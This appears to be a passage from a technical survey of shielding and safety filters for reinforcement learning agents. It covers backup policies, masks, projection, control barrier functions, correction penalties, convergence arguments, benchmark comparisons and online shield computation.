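The hopping robot's perfect score is misleading because the shield intervened at every step. The backup policy earned all 1,000 points by keeping the robot upright, and the learned policy never acted. The backup region was too small for the robot to hop and return to it.

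The shield needs more prior knowledge than the phrase "unknown dynamics" suggests, because someone has to prove that the backup region is safe, and that proof requires a reliable model of at least that region. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup policy from the simulator's own dynamics.

The guarantee also assumes that the uncertainty margins are accurate. Early in training they weren't, and the shielded agents violated the rules. It further assumes that the predictions follow a normal distribution. In the simplest obstacle task, Goodall and Belardinelli's statistical tests rejected this at 13 of 21 prediction steps. With 5,000 samples, the tests could detect small deviations, but small deviations matter when the shield relies on events with a probability of one in 100,000.

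The safety checks are also slow. In a timing test on the pole-balancing task, one check took 0.7 seconds for a horizon of 5 steps and 6.5 seconds for 100, while balancing a real pole requires corrections many times a second.

### Learning the backup policy too

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli extend recovery-based shielding to *regular safety properties*, rules that a finite automaton can check, such as the minimum valve times for the water tank. This version doesn't use Gaussian processes. The agent also learns the backup policy, which minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule and counts late violations as much as early ones.

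The shield permits an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit for that step. These limits add up to at most the total risk ε. The guarantee depends on how the program obtains the risk:

- If it knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step.
- If it estimates them from experience, the guarantee holds once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough.
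- If it learns the risks directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

The number of trials required for each action in each state can be very large. It grows in proportion to (H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ), where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the accepted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance of failure. With H = 10, ε′ = 1 percent, 100 states, four actions and δ = 5 percent, this comes to about 900 million trials per action and state, leaving out constant factors.

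Agents did much better in practice than this bound suggests. On a media streaming task that required a 96 percent probability of safety, the version without a model reached 96.1 percent by the end of training, and the version with an estimated model reached 98.5 percent. On a bridge-crossing task that required 99 percent, they reached 99.5 and 98.5 percent respectively, and the second figure's shortfall is within the margin of error. An agent with a tuned penalty did as well on an easier bridge task and better on a navigation task, though with no guarantee of doing so.

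Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version that knows the probabilities with the 2025 risk-budget shield. The risk-budget shield is optimal in theory, but it earned less reward in all four tasks because the extra budget choices are hard to learn.

### Models learned from scratch

Earlier work also tried to learn the whole model during training. One approach is automata learning, in which a program records sequences of actions and observations and merges situations that had similar consequences into one state. The program then computes a shield from the resulting automaton, lets the agent collect more data under this shield, and repeats.

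*Latent shielding*, which dates from 2022, does something similar for agents that take images as input. A neural network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns to predict how these numbers change. The shield uses the network to simulate what could happen after the proposed action. Goodall and Belardinelli tested a version of the *RECREG* method that simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps each. The backup policy takes over if more than 1 percent of these futures break the rule.

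They compared it with an unshielded agent and with approximate model-based shielding, a latent method from 2023. Each cell gives the return and then the number of violations per 10,000 steps.

| Task | No shield | 2023 latent shield | 2026 latent shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest*: keep oxygen, avoid hits, surface only with a diver | 2,440 / 5.3 | 2,350 / 4.2 | 3,140 / 4.4 |
| *Seaquest*: surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 2,440 / 17.9 | 2,480 / 2.0 | 2,700 / 2.5 |
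| Steer a simple robot around hazards | 22.2 / 562 | 16.7 / 38 | 17.3 / 50 |
| The same with more obstacles | 20.6 / 1,880 | 6.4 / 126 | 7.9 / 213 |
| Steer a car around hazards | 17.4 / 836 | 7.3 / 55 | 7.6 / 37 |

The newer shield prevented roughly nine in ten violations in the robot and car tasks, but returns fell by 22 to 62 percent. Under the first *Seaquest* rule, violations fell by only a sixth, because playing well already requires following most of the rule. None of the shields eliminated violations, and no proof bounds the error in the network's predictions.

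Better networks could reduce the number of violations further, but an agent that starts with no knowledge can't avoid them all. Two environments might be identical except for one untested action, which leads to the goal in the first and destroys the drone in the second. Until the drone tries this action, its data are the same in both, so any learning method that would eventually try it in the first environment is equally likely to try it in the second. A method that never tries it is safe in both, but never reaches the goal in the first.

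Only prior knowledge can resolve this dilemma. Feng and colleagues assume that the slope of a track changes gradually, so measurements at safe points help predict the slope ahead. In a simulator, the first crashes do no harm, and a person can block dangerous actions until a program has learned to block them.

### When the agent can't tell where it is

Even a complete model may not be enough if the sensors don't reveal the current state. Goodall and Belardinelli note that safety is still possible if the designer knows which transitions can occur. The shield then keeps a list of every state the agent might be in. After each action, it replaces the list with all the states that could follow from those on it and that fit the new observation.

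The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state on the list. Suppose a drone in fog is in one of two cells that look the same to its camera, and buildings block the way north and south in both.

| Action | In cell A | In cell B | Permitted if the drone could be in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | Reaches the customer | Crashes | No |
| West | Crashes | Reaches the customer | No |
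| Hover | Stays in A | Stays in B | Yes |

The drone could deliver in one step if its cell were known. Because it isn't, the shield permits only hovering, which provides no new information, so the drone stays safe but never delivers. This holds even if the drone is 99.9 percent likely to be in cell A, because the list records only which states are possible. A shield with a risk limit of 0.1 percent could let it fly east.

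An action that provides information would solve the problem. If the drone could safely switch on a radio beacon that responds only in cell A, the shield would rule out one of the cells and permit the delivery.

The program has to compute the winning region over lists of states rather than checking each state separately, because an action can be safe in both A and B but lead to two new states that look alike and have no safe action in common. With 20 states there are more than a million possible lists, so this quickly becomes impractical as models grow.

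### Hard limit or estimate?

All of these shields can override the agent. They differ in whether anything proves that they override it often enough.

| What the designer has | What the shield guarantees | Hard limit or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All possible outcomes, and samples of every action | Risk within the limit from the first step, with a stated confidence | Hard limit at that confidence |
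| Equations with correct bounds on the unknown parts and a correct noise model | Total risk within a fixed budget | Hard limit |
| A proven backup region and a learned model of everything else | Bounded risk per step once the uncertainty margins are accurate | Hard limit inside the region under the backup policy, estimate outside it |
| Only the agent's own experience, in a small environment | Safety after enough training | Estimate during training |
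| A neural network that predicts the future | None without a bound on its errors | Estimate |
| All possible transitions, but incomplete observations | No violations if a safe policy exists from the start, possibly no progress | Hard limit |

A designer can assess a method that isn't in the table by asking how its shield would handle a danger that has never appeared in the data. An interval shield would still restrict the dangerous action, because an action with few trials has a wide interval. A shield built from raw frequencies or a neural network may permit it, because the data contain no failures from that action. The Gaussian process shield is in between, because its margins widen where data are scarce, but it learns from the data how fast to widen them.

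A learned shield's estimate of which actions are safe may be good enough in a game or a simulator. On a machine that could injure someone, the designer can still use a learned shield to improve performance, but should put a simpler shield with a proven limit around it. For a delivery drone, the simpler shield could be a rule that keeps it far enough from buildings to stop in any wind the designer considers possible.

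## Replacing an unsafe action and learning from the correction

When a shield rejects an action, it has to execute another one, and the agent has to learn from a step in which its chosen action wasn't taken. Designers have several options for both. With a correct shield, all of these options are equally safe because only permitted actions reach the environment, but the agent learns better with some than with others.

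### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield gives the agent the set of permitted actions before it chooses, so there is nothing to correct. The shield must be able to compute the whole set at every step, and the learning algorithm must be able to accept it. A post-shield only has to check one proposed action and have one safe replacement available. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

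A post-shield's substitute may have little to do with the action the agent chose, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list. Suppose a drone ranks east first, north second and west third, and buildings stand to the east and north. The shield goes down the list and executes west. It chooses an action itself only if every action on the list is unsafe. If the list contains all actions, the shield always executes the agent's highest-ranked permitted action, just as a mask would for an agent that always takes its best-rated option.

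A ranked list also gives the agent more to learn from, because it can update its estimate for each rejected action as well as for the executed one. An agent that ranks three actions can make up to four updates per step, if the shield rejects all three and substitutes another. In a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or paid a penalty settled on worse paths. This is one small example with only four possible moves, so ranking three left the shield only one other move to choose.

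### Three ways to handle a continuous action

An agent can't rank every possible speed or steering angle. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods for such continuous actions. A drone in a corridor, for example, might choose a sideways speed each second, between −1 and 1 metres per second. Only speeds from −0.2 to 0.2 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 0.5.

- *Replacement* executes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. It either draws one at random from the safe range, such as −0.07, or calls a fail-safe controller, which might steer the drone towards the middle of the corridor.
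- *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 0.2.
- *Continuous masking* shrinks the whole range of actions to fit the safe range, so 0.5 becomes 0.1.

The simplest continuous mask uses the formula

executed action = (a − a_min) · (s_max − s_min) / (a_max − a_min) + s_min,

where a is the proposal, a_min and a_max are the limits of the full range, and s_min and s_max are the limits of the safe range. Here this gives (0.5 + 1) · 0.4/2 − 0.2 = 0.1.

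Replacement and projection leave a safe proposal unchanged, but this mask changes almost every proposal. For example, it turns a safe proposed speed of 0.15 into 0.03. The agent can still fly at 0.15 by proposing 0.75, but the same proposal produces a different speed whenever the safe range changes, so the agent has to learn to allow for this.

The methods also change how the agent explores. Suppose an untrained agent proposes all speeds with equal probability, so 80 percent of its proposals are unsafe. Projection moves half of these to each edge of the safe range, so the drone flies at exactly −0.2 on 40 percent of steps and at 0.2 on another 40 percent. Random replacement and masking spread the executed speeds evenly across the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting to the edge often left a smaller safe range at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could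 leave the agent with almost no choice of action.

### Finding the safe range

One way to find the safe range is to compute a *reachable set*, which contains every state that could follow an action. Suppose the walls are 0.4 metres to either side of the drone, and wind can shift it by up to 0.2 metres per second. After one second at speed a, the drone will be between a − 0.2 and a + 0.2 metres from its starting point. It therefore stays between the walls if a is between −0.2 and 0.2.

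The drone must also have a safe action afterwards. If the wind carries it to the right-hand wall, it can still fly left at any speed from 0.2 to 0.6, so the range is correct. Krasowski and colleagues report that a method that handles safe regions of any shape becomes infeasible with more than about four state variables. Methods that restrict the regions to simpler shapes can handle larger systems.

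*Predictive control* suits machines that can't stop immediately. At each step, the filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal, stays safe for a fixed number of steps, and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. For a drone, this could be hovering away from the walls. The filter executes only the first action of the plan and then searches again. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one, which still leads to the safe region. (The recovery-based shield in the previous section uses a similar test, but it hands control to a backup policy instead of looking for the nearest safe action.)

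A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits an action only if h doesn't fall too quickly:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The function α increases with h and equals zero at h = 0, so the limit becomes stricter as the system approaches danger.

Suppose the drone is in still air, h is its distance to the right-hand wall, and α(h) = 0.5h. Flying right at speed a reduces h at the rate a, so the condition becomes a ≤ 0.5h. The drone may fly towards the wall at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away, but only at up to 0.05 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away, and it may not move any further right once it reaches the wall. A second barrier function for the left-hand wall gives the other limit on a, −0.2.

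If the action affects the rate of change linearly, as it does here, each barrier sets a linear limit on the action. Finding the nearest safe action is then a quadratic program, which computers can solve efficiently. Finding h is the difficult part. If the agent controls the drone's acceleration instead of its speed, h can no longer be just the distance to the wall, because a distant drone may be flying too fast to stop in time. Moving obstacles make h even harder to find.

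### A safe action must always exist

None of these methods works if the safe range is empty. If the walls were only 0.15 metres to either side of the drone, the wind could push it into one of them whatever speed it chose. A safety rule is *realizable* if a safe action exists in every situation that the environment can produce. For the finite games described earlier, the winning region shows whether the rule is realizable. A continuous system has infinitely many situations, so a program can't check them one at a time.

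Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check realizability before the robot runs. They write the rules in LTL modulo theories, the version of LTL with formulas about numbers. Such a check may never finish in general, so to guarantee that it does, they allow only rules for which the relevant part of the next state follows from the current state and action.

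Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that navigates among unknown obstacles using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. When the only rule was to avoid collisions, some agents moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The researchers therefore added a rule against repeating a recent action in the same place. The two rules can conflict because a robot that stays in one place long enough may use up all its collision-free options.

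With a coarse division of the actions and a memory of 100 steps, the robot ran out of safe actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With a finer division and the same memory, it never ran out, but the formal check showed that it still could. Zero failures in 500 tests only suggests that the failure rate is below about 0.6 percent, and a rate near that limit may be too high for a real robot.

Kim and colleagues then added a realizable shield to already trained agents. The table shows how often two of these agents reached the goal and how often they collided. The "blind" agent received no lidar data, but its shield did.

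| Shield | Trained agent: success | Collisions | Blind agent: success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 3% | 22% | 78% |
| Collision rule | 87% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Collision and repetition rules | 90% | 0% | 47% | 1% |
| Both rules, nearest safe turn | 92% | 0% | 69% | 1% |

The collision rule turned most of the blind agent's crashes into episodes that ended without reaching the goal. Choosing the safe turn closest to the agent's proposal, instead of any safe action, helped the blind agent a lot and the trained one only a little (last row). The remaining collisions happened because the lidar had too few beams to detect every obstacle, and realizability guarantees a safe action only with respect to what the sensors detect.

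### What to record after a correction

These agents had finished learning. When the shield corrects an agent that is still learning, the designer has to choose which action the program records. The recorded next state and the reward, apart from any penalty, always come from the executed action. The table shows the four options for a proposed action of 0.5, an executed action of 0.2 and a reward of 1. The penalty is the squared distance between the two actions, (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09.

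| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 0.5 | 1 |
| Penalise the proposed action | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Credit the executed action | 0.2 | 1 |
| Do both | 0.5 and 0.2, as separate records | 0.91 and 1 |

Whether to record the proposed action or the corrected one depends partly on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, so they should record the proposal. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A speed of 0.2 is three standard deviations from the mean, so the policy would almost never propose it. If the program recorded 0.2 after every correction, the update would treat a very unlikely choice as a typical one. This resembles the error of applying a discrete mask when sampling an action but not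 when computing the update.

*Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can also credit the outcome to the executed action. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe this as treating the filter as an expert the agent can learn from.

In pendulum experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, PPO with discrete actions and projection had an average reward of −0.15 when it credited the reward to the proposed action and −0.52 when it credited the executed action. Values closer to zero are better. The off-policy algorithm TD3 reached −0.07 with either option.

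With a discrete mask, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so this choice doesn't arise. For a continuous mask, Krasowski and colleagues advise against recording the rescaled action, because the mask changes almost every action and the records would no longer be consistent with the policy.

### Why an agent may keep proposing unsafe actions

An agent that gets full credit for a proposal the shield corrected may have no reason to stop making such proposals. With projection, the drone in the corridor flies at 0.2 whether the agent proposes 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so all three proposals lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect *action aliasing* and analyse it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

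Suppose the best safe speed is 0.1 and the shield lowers any proposal above 0.2 to 0.2. An agent that proposes 0.5 gets the return for 0.2, and a slightly higher or lower proposal would get the same return. If the agent has learned the returns accurately, its estimate is flat between 0.2 and 1. An algorithm that improves the policy by following the slope of this estimate then finds a slope of zero at 0.5, so the agent can stay there indefinitely.

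An agent's unsafe proposals do no harm while the shield is active. Alshiekh and colleagues note that they can even be part of an optimal policy, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. But the designer can't safely remove the shield after training, even if the agent was penalised for corrections, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

Random replacement also gives all unsafe proposals the same expected result, the average over all safe actions. That average is usually worse than the result of the best safe action, so the agent has a stronger incentive to propose safe actions. This may explain why Krasowski and colleagues found far fewer interventions with replacement than with projection.

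### Penalising corrections

If the penalty grows with the size of the correction, a proposal of 0.5 scores worse than one of 0.3, so the agent moves back towards the safe limit of 0.2. Once it is close to the limit, random exploration takes it into the safe range, where it can discover that 0.1 is better. A constant penalty gives less guidance because it lowers the value of all unsafe proposals equally, so it helps only once the agent has also tried some safe ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared size of the correction.

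Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties while comparing two ways of including projection in training. In the first, the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment and learns its effects from experience. In the second, the filter is part of the policy, and the algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. They prove that both have the same best achievable return.

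Action aliasing affects the second version more. When the agent proposes 0.5, a small change to the proposal leaves the executed action at 0.2, so the calculated gradient is exactly zero. In the first version, the agent's estimate of the returns is never perfectly flat, and errors in that estimate can move the agent off the plateau.

Markgraf and colleagues trained agents on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, managing a building's energy use, and navigating around obstacles. With TD3 and no penalty, the first version did clearly better in every task except the pendulum, where the second did slightly better. They then added a penalty to the first version and tried two remedies for the second, one that directly discourages large corrections and one that trains a separate estimate of future penalties. With the better of the two remedies, the second version matched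 or beat the first in every task, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

For A2C, an on-policy algorithm that estimates the value of states but not of individual actions, the two versions produce identical updates. Penalties improved A2C's results greatly on the pendulum and drone tasks and slightly on energy management, but worsened them slightly in navigation.

The shortest routes in the navigation task pass close to obstacles, so the best action is often at the edge of the safe range. A2C draws its actions at random around an average, and if that average is near the edge, many of the actions fall outside the safe range and incur penalties. The agent probably learned to keep farther from obstacles than necessary. A penalty can also be too large, as it was for TD3 on the pendulum, where higher penalty weights sometimes reduced performance considerably.

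Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied penalties on a small quadrotor drone, in simulation and in real flights, using a filter based on predictive control. When they trained a controller without the filter and added the filter afterwards, the drone followed its path poorly. One known cause of such behaviour is chattering, in which a controller repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter repeatedly stops it.

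They then trained with the filter active, penalised corrections, and started episodes only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. These changes eliminated violations during training, and the drone learned faster, flew better and chattered less. This is good evidence for training with the same filter that will be active later, although an agent trained this way may depend on the filter.

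### Why learning still converges

A shield changes what happens when the agent acts, so a convergence proof for the original environment doesn't automatically apply. Alshiekh and colleagues show how to extend such proofs by treating the shield and the environment as a single MDP, called the *product MDP*:

1. Each state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the environment and q is the state of the shield.
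2. A pre-shield deletes the forbidden actions from each pair. A post-shield keeps them, but gives each one the consequences of its substitute. If the shield executes the substitute b with probability ρ(b), the forbidden action leads to the next environment state s′ with probability Σ ρ(b) · P(s, b, s′), where the sum runs over all substitutes. Its expected reward is the corresponding average.
3. The next pair and the expected reward therefore depend only on the current pair and the agent's action, so the combination is an ordinary MDP.
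4. Any algorithm that converges on every ordinary MDP also converges on this one.

One of this argument's three conditions is that the agent must be able to observe the shield's state, as in the water tank example, unless the environment's state already reveals it.

The shield's method of choosing substitutes must also stay the same throughout training, though it may depend on the current state and the agent's ranked list. A human supervisor who becomes more lenient over time would violate this condition. A shield that revises its limits as it collects data can also violate it, at least until the limits settle.

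Finally, the learning algorithm needs a convergence guarantee of its own. Q-learning has one when it stores a separate value for each state-action pair and tries every pair often enough, but most algorithms that use deep networks lack one.

Even when all three conditions hold, the agent converges only to the best policy the shield allows, as with a mask. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter doesn't reduce the agent's eventual performance if the filter is permissive enough. In two simulated tasks with five training runs each, a filter that simulated future steps prevented every violation, and the agents performed at least as well as unconstrained ones.

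### Which method works best

Krasowski and colleagues published the first comparison of all three methods in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They used five learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each combination ten times and gave every method the same set of safe states.

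The unshielded agents violated the safety specification even after their learning had converged, but the shielded agents never did. On the drone task, random replacement earned the highest average reward of the three methods when agents received full credit for their proposals, and it also intervened least. A constant penalty for corrections improved both replacement and projection, which then outperformed the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, probably because the replacement action is often very different from the one the agent proposed.

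Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. Projection was difficult to implement, and small rounding errors sometimes left its optimization problem without a solution. They found that combining a fail-safe controller with a penalty was simple to implement and among the best-performing approaches.

Their continuous mask was seriously limited because it required the safe set to be a box with sides parallel to the axes and the same centre as the full range of actions. Suppose a machine has two controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, and an action is safe if their sum is between −0.2 and 0.2. The safe actions form a diagonal band, and the largest such box inside it covers only about 5 percent of the band.

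Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed this handicap with three masks for other convex sets:

- The *ray mask* moves each action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe set. The further the proposal is from the centre, the closer the result is to the edge.
- The *generator mask* describes the safe set as a sum of line segments, and the agent chooses a position along each segment.
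- The *distributional mask* sets the policy's probability to zero outside the safe set and draws from what remains, much like a discrete mask.

They compared these masks with random replacement and an unrestricted agent, training each method ten times with PPO. The table shows the average returns after training.

| Task | Unrestricted | Replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
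|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal behind an obstacle | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 | −13.7 |
| Stabilise a drone in a plane | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Stabilise a drone in three dimensions | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walk within a power limit | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Too slow to test |

Replacement did about as well as the masks on the two drone tasks, which are similar to the one in the earlier benchmark. The masks did much better on the other two tasks, although returns in the walking task varied widely between runs. Replacement's advantage in 2022 therefore seems to have come partly from the choice of tasks and partly from the early mask's limitations.

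Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks do better when safe actions aren't too small a share of all actions. The share was about 70 percent in the goal task and 25 to 28 percent in the drone tasks. The walking task doesn't fit this pattern, since only about 8 percent of actions were within the power limit. The reason may be that an untrained agent in that task rarely proposes a permitted action. Replacement then executes random movements most of the time, so the agent's choices have little effect, whereas under a mask they always matter.

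Experiments by Markgraf and colleagues suggest that projection performed poorly in 2022 at least partly because of action aliasing, which a well-chosen penalty can often overcome. But they didn't test replacement or masks, and Stolz and colleagues didn't test projection or add a penalty to replacement. The improved versions of all three methods still need to be compared on the same tasks.

Until then, the choice depends mainly on what the designer can compute. The newer masks need the whole set of safe actions in convex form at every step. They can't handle a set in two separate pieces, such as when a drone may pass an obstacle on either side but not fly straight ahead. Projection can work directly from the safety constraints, but it must solve an optimisation problem whenever the proposed action is unsafe. Replacement with a fail-safe controller needs only one action known to be safe and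 a way to check the proposed action.

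## Measuring what masks and shields cost

A mask or shield may rule out the best way of doing the task. It also changes what the agent experiences during training, and computing which actions are permitted takes time. These effects need separate measurements, because a shield can lower the best achievable reward and still help the agent learn.

### Reward cost

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The *reward cost* of a mask or shield is the best return achievable without the limit minus the best return achievable within it:

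reward cost = max J(π) over all policies − max J(π) over policies that take only permitted actions.

A mask or shield never increases the maximum return an agent can achieve, because an unrestricted agent can follow any policy that a restricted agent can.

The cost is zero exactly when some optimal policy takes only permitted actions. Such a policy reaches the first maximum while obeying the limit, so the two maxima are equal. Conversely, if they are equal, the best permitted policy earns as much as any policy can, which makes it optimal. (Both points also hold for shields with memory, because in an MDP no amount of memory raises the best achievable return.)

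Suppose a drone earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 1 point per step. The route through a gap between two buildings takes 6 steps and the route around them takes 10, so the returns are 14 and 10. If the drone would always get through the gap safely, a shield that blocks that route as too narrow lowers the best permitted return by 4 points. A shield with a better wind model might allow the route on calm days. If half of all days are calm, the best permitted return averages 12 and the loss falls to 2 points.

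This shield blocks one action in one cell, which the drone meets at most once per flight. The intervention rate is therefore a poor guide to the reward cost. For any policy, the shortfall from the best return is the expected sum, over all its steps, of

max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a),

where a is the action it takes in state s, the maximum runs over all actions b, and Q assumes unrestricted behaviour afterwards. (With discounting, later terms count for less.) A single forced choice can account for the whole sum. An agent can also trigger a correction at every step and lose nothing, if each substitute happens to be the best action.

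Masks and shields reduce performance most when they permit few useful actions. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever because its safety check is so conservative.

### Learning speed

For a small model, a program can compute the reward cost exactly by solving for the best policy twice, once with all actions and once with only the permitted ones. For larger problems, researchers train an agent with the limit and another without it, then compare their returns. But trained agents rarely reach the best achievable return, so this comparison also measures how well each agent learned:

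shielded return − unshielded return = unshielded agent's shortfall − shielded agent's shortfall − reward cost.

Suppose that after brief training the unshielded drone averages 7 points out of a possible 14, and the shielded drone averages 9 out of a possible 10. The shielded drone is 2 points ahead, even though the shield lowers its maximum score by 4, because it is 1 point below its maximum while the unshielded drone is 7 below. With enough further training, the unshielded drone could overtake the shielded one.

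Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, show how a shield can speed up learning. They used six grid tasks where the agent has incomplete information and rarely finds a reward by chance. Their shield keeps the agent away from dangerous states and from states from which it could no longer reach the goal. In one task, the agent has to cross a field of traps. Moving at random, it hit a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47 random steps on average, so even an untrained agent saw the reward early.

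The gain was much smaller in a task where the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. An agent moving at random succeeded in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it, and the shield improved training only marginally. The shield seldom blocked an action, and the collisions it prevented were unlikely anyway.

### Fair comparisons

Many experiments subtract points for each violation. A correct shield prevents violations, so only the unshielded agent loses these points. Suppose the gap between the buildings now carries a 10 percent risk of a crash that ends the flight after three steps.

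| Penalty for a crash | Average return through the gap | Return around the buildings | Reward cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 7.3 | 10 | 0 |

Every row has the same flights and crashes. Counting crashes against an agent is reasonable, but a penalty chosen to make training work may be a poor measure of the actual harm. A comparison is easier to interpret if it reports task reward and the number of violations separately.

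Experimenters can favour the shielded agent in other ways too. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found three kinds of unequal treatment:

- Only the safe agents started from a restricted set of positions, so the ordinary agents had to learn a harder task.
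- The simulation continued after a crash, so the ordinary agents also had to learn what to do in situations from which no real vehicle could recover.
- The experimenters tuned the learning settings for the safe method and left the ordinary one at its defaults.

After Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise studies that report a single training run, because luck alone can make one run much better than another.

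A shielded agent also benefits from its shield's model of the environment, which an unshielded agent lacks. This advantage is harder to remove, but Carr and colleagues partly controlled for it by giving some unshielded agents a list of the states they might be in, computed from the same model. The list helped these agents learn faster, but less than the shield did, and they still violated the rules.

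### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first training experiments with shields of this type, on problems that now look small.

| Task | Safety rules | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 grid | Don't hit walls, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Faster learning |
| 15 by 9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | Best path found by one of the shielded versions |
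| Car driving around a block | Don't hit walls | Faster learning |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before oxygen runs out, don't surface early without a diver | No change in score |
| Water tank | Don't overflow or run dry, hold each valve setting for three seconds | Same final policy quality, reached much sooner |

The shielded agents broke no rule in any of these tasks, but the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel scene and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so it had to start turning well before it reached a wall.

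In the grid worlds and the driving task, violations reduced the unshielded agents' returns, which exaggerates the shield's advantage in the task itself. The water tank gives better evidence of whether a shield reduces reward. Q-learning and SARSA both reached an optimal policy with and without the shield, so the limit apparently didn't reduce reward in the long run. The unchanged score in *Seaquest* also suggests that the shield sacrificed little reward, but a submarine that runs out of oxygen can't keep scoring, so the first rule mostly forbids bad play.

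### The 2026 experiments

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on two maps based on MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. On the first, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava. On these tiles it has a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for falling into the lava.

One experiment compared unshielded agents with agents under two shields, one that blocked actions with a risk above 1 percent and one that blocked those above 0.1 percent. Each result is an average over five training runs. With either shield, the agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into lava only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

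The few falls under the shields don't indicate a fault, because the threshold limits the risk of each action and not the total.

Even the stricter shield didn't obviously reduce reward, possibly because it mainly keeps the agent farther from the lava and this task doesn't penalize extra steps. The penalty for falling also widens the difference in returns. An agent that reaches the goal in 90 percent of episodes and falls in the other 10 percent averages 0.8, but would average 0.9 if falls earned zero.

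On the second map, another robot patrols a fixed route and tries to catch the agent. The agent again receives 1 for reaching the goal, and it loses 1 if the robot catches it and 0.01 for every step. This time the shield allowed no risk, even if the other robot made the worst possible moves. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agents never learned to avoid the robot effectively, and their rewards stayed low.

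This is a large benefit, but the conditions were ideal for a shield because its model came from the map and matched the environment exactly. A hand-built model that is overly strict could make the agent lose more reward.

### Computing the shield during operation

The 2017 shields took at most two seconds to synthesise, and the 2026 software also synthesises its shields once, before training. For larger problems, synthesis can take hours and the resulting table of permitted actions can use a lot of memory. *Online shielding* avoids the table by analysing only the situations the agent is about to reach.

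Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by making the other snake crash into it. The snakes can change direction only at crossings, so the shield can work while its snake is moving along a corridor:

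1. When the snake enters a corridor, the program builds a model of the next crossing and the steps after it, including every move the opponent could make.
2. For each exit from the crossing, it computes the lowest achievable risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps.
3. If the opponent chooses a turn in the meantime, the program can update these risks.
4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the exits that are too risky.

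Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 of these computations for each setting. Looking ahead up to 17 steps always took less than a second. Looking ahead 20 steps took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. Looking ahead close to 30 steps took more than 10 seconds on average and minutes at worst. By comparison, the ten-step shield for Pac-Man described earlier took over five hours to compute in advance.

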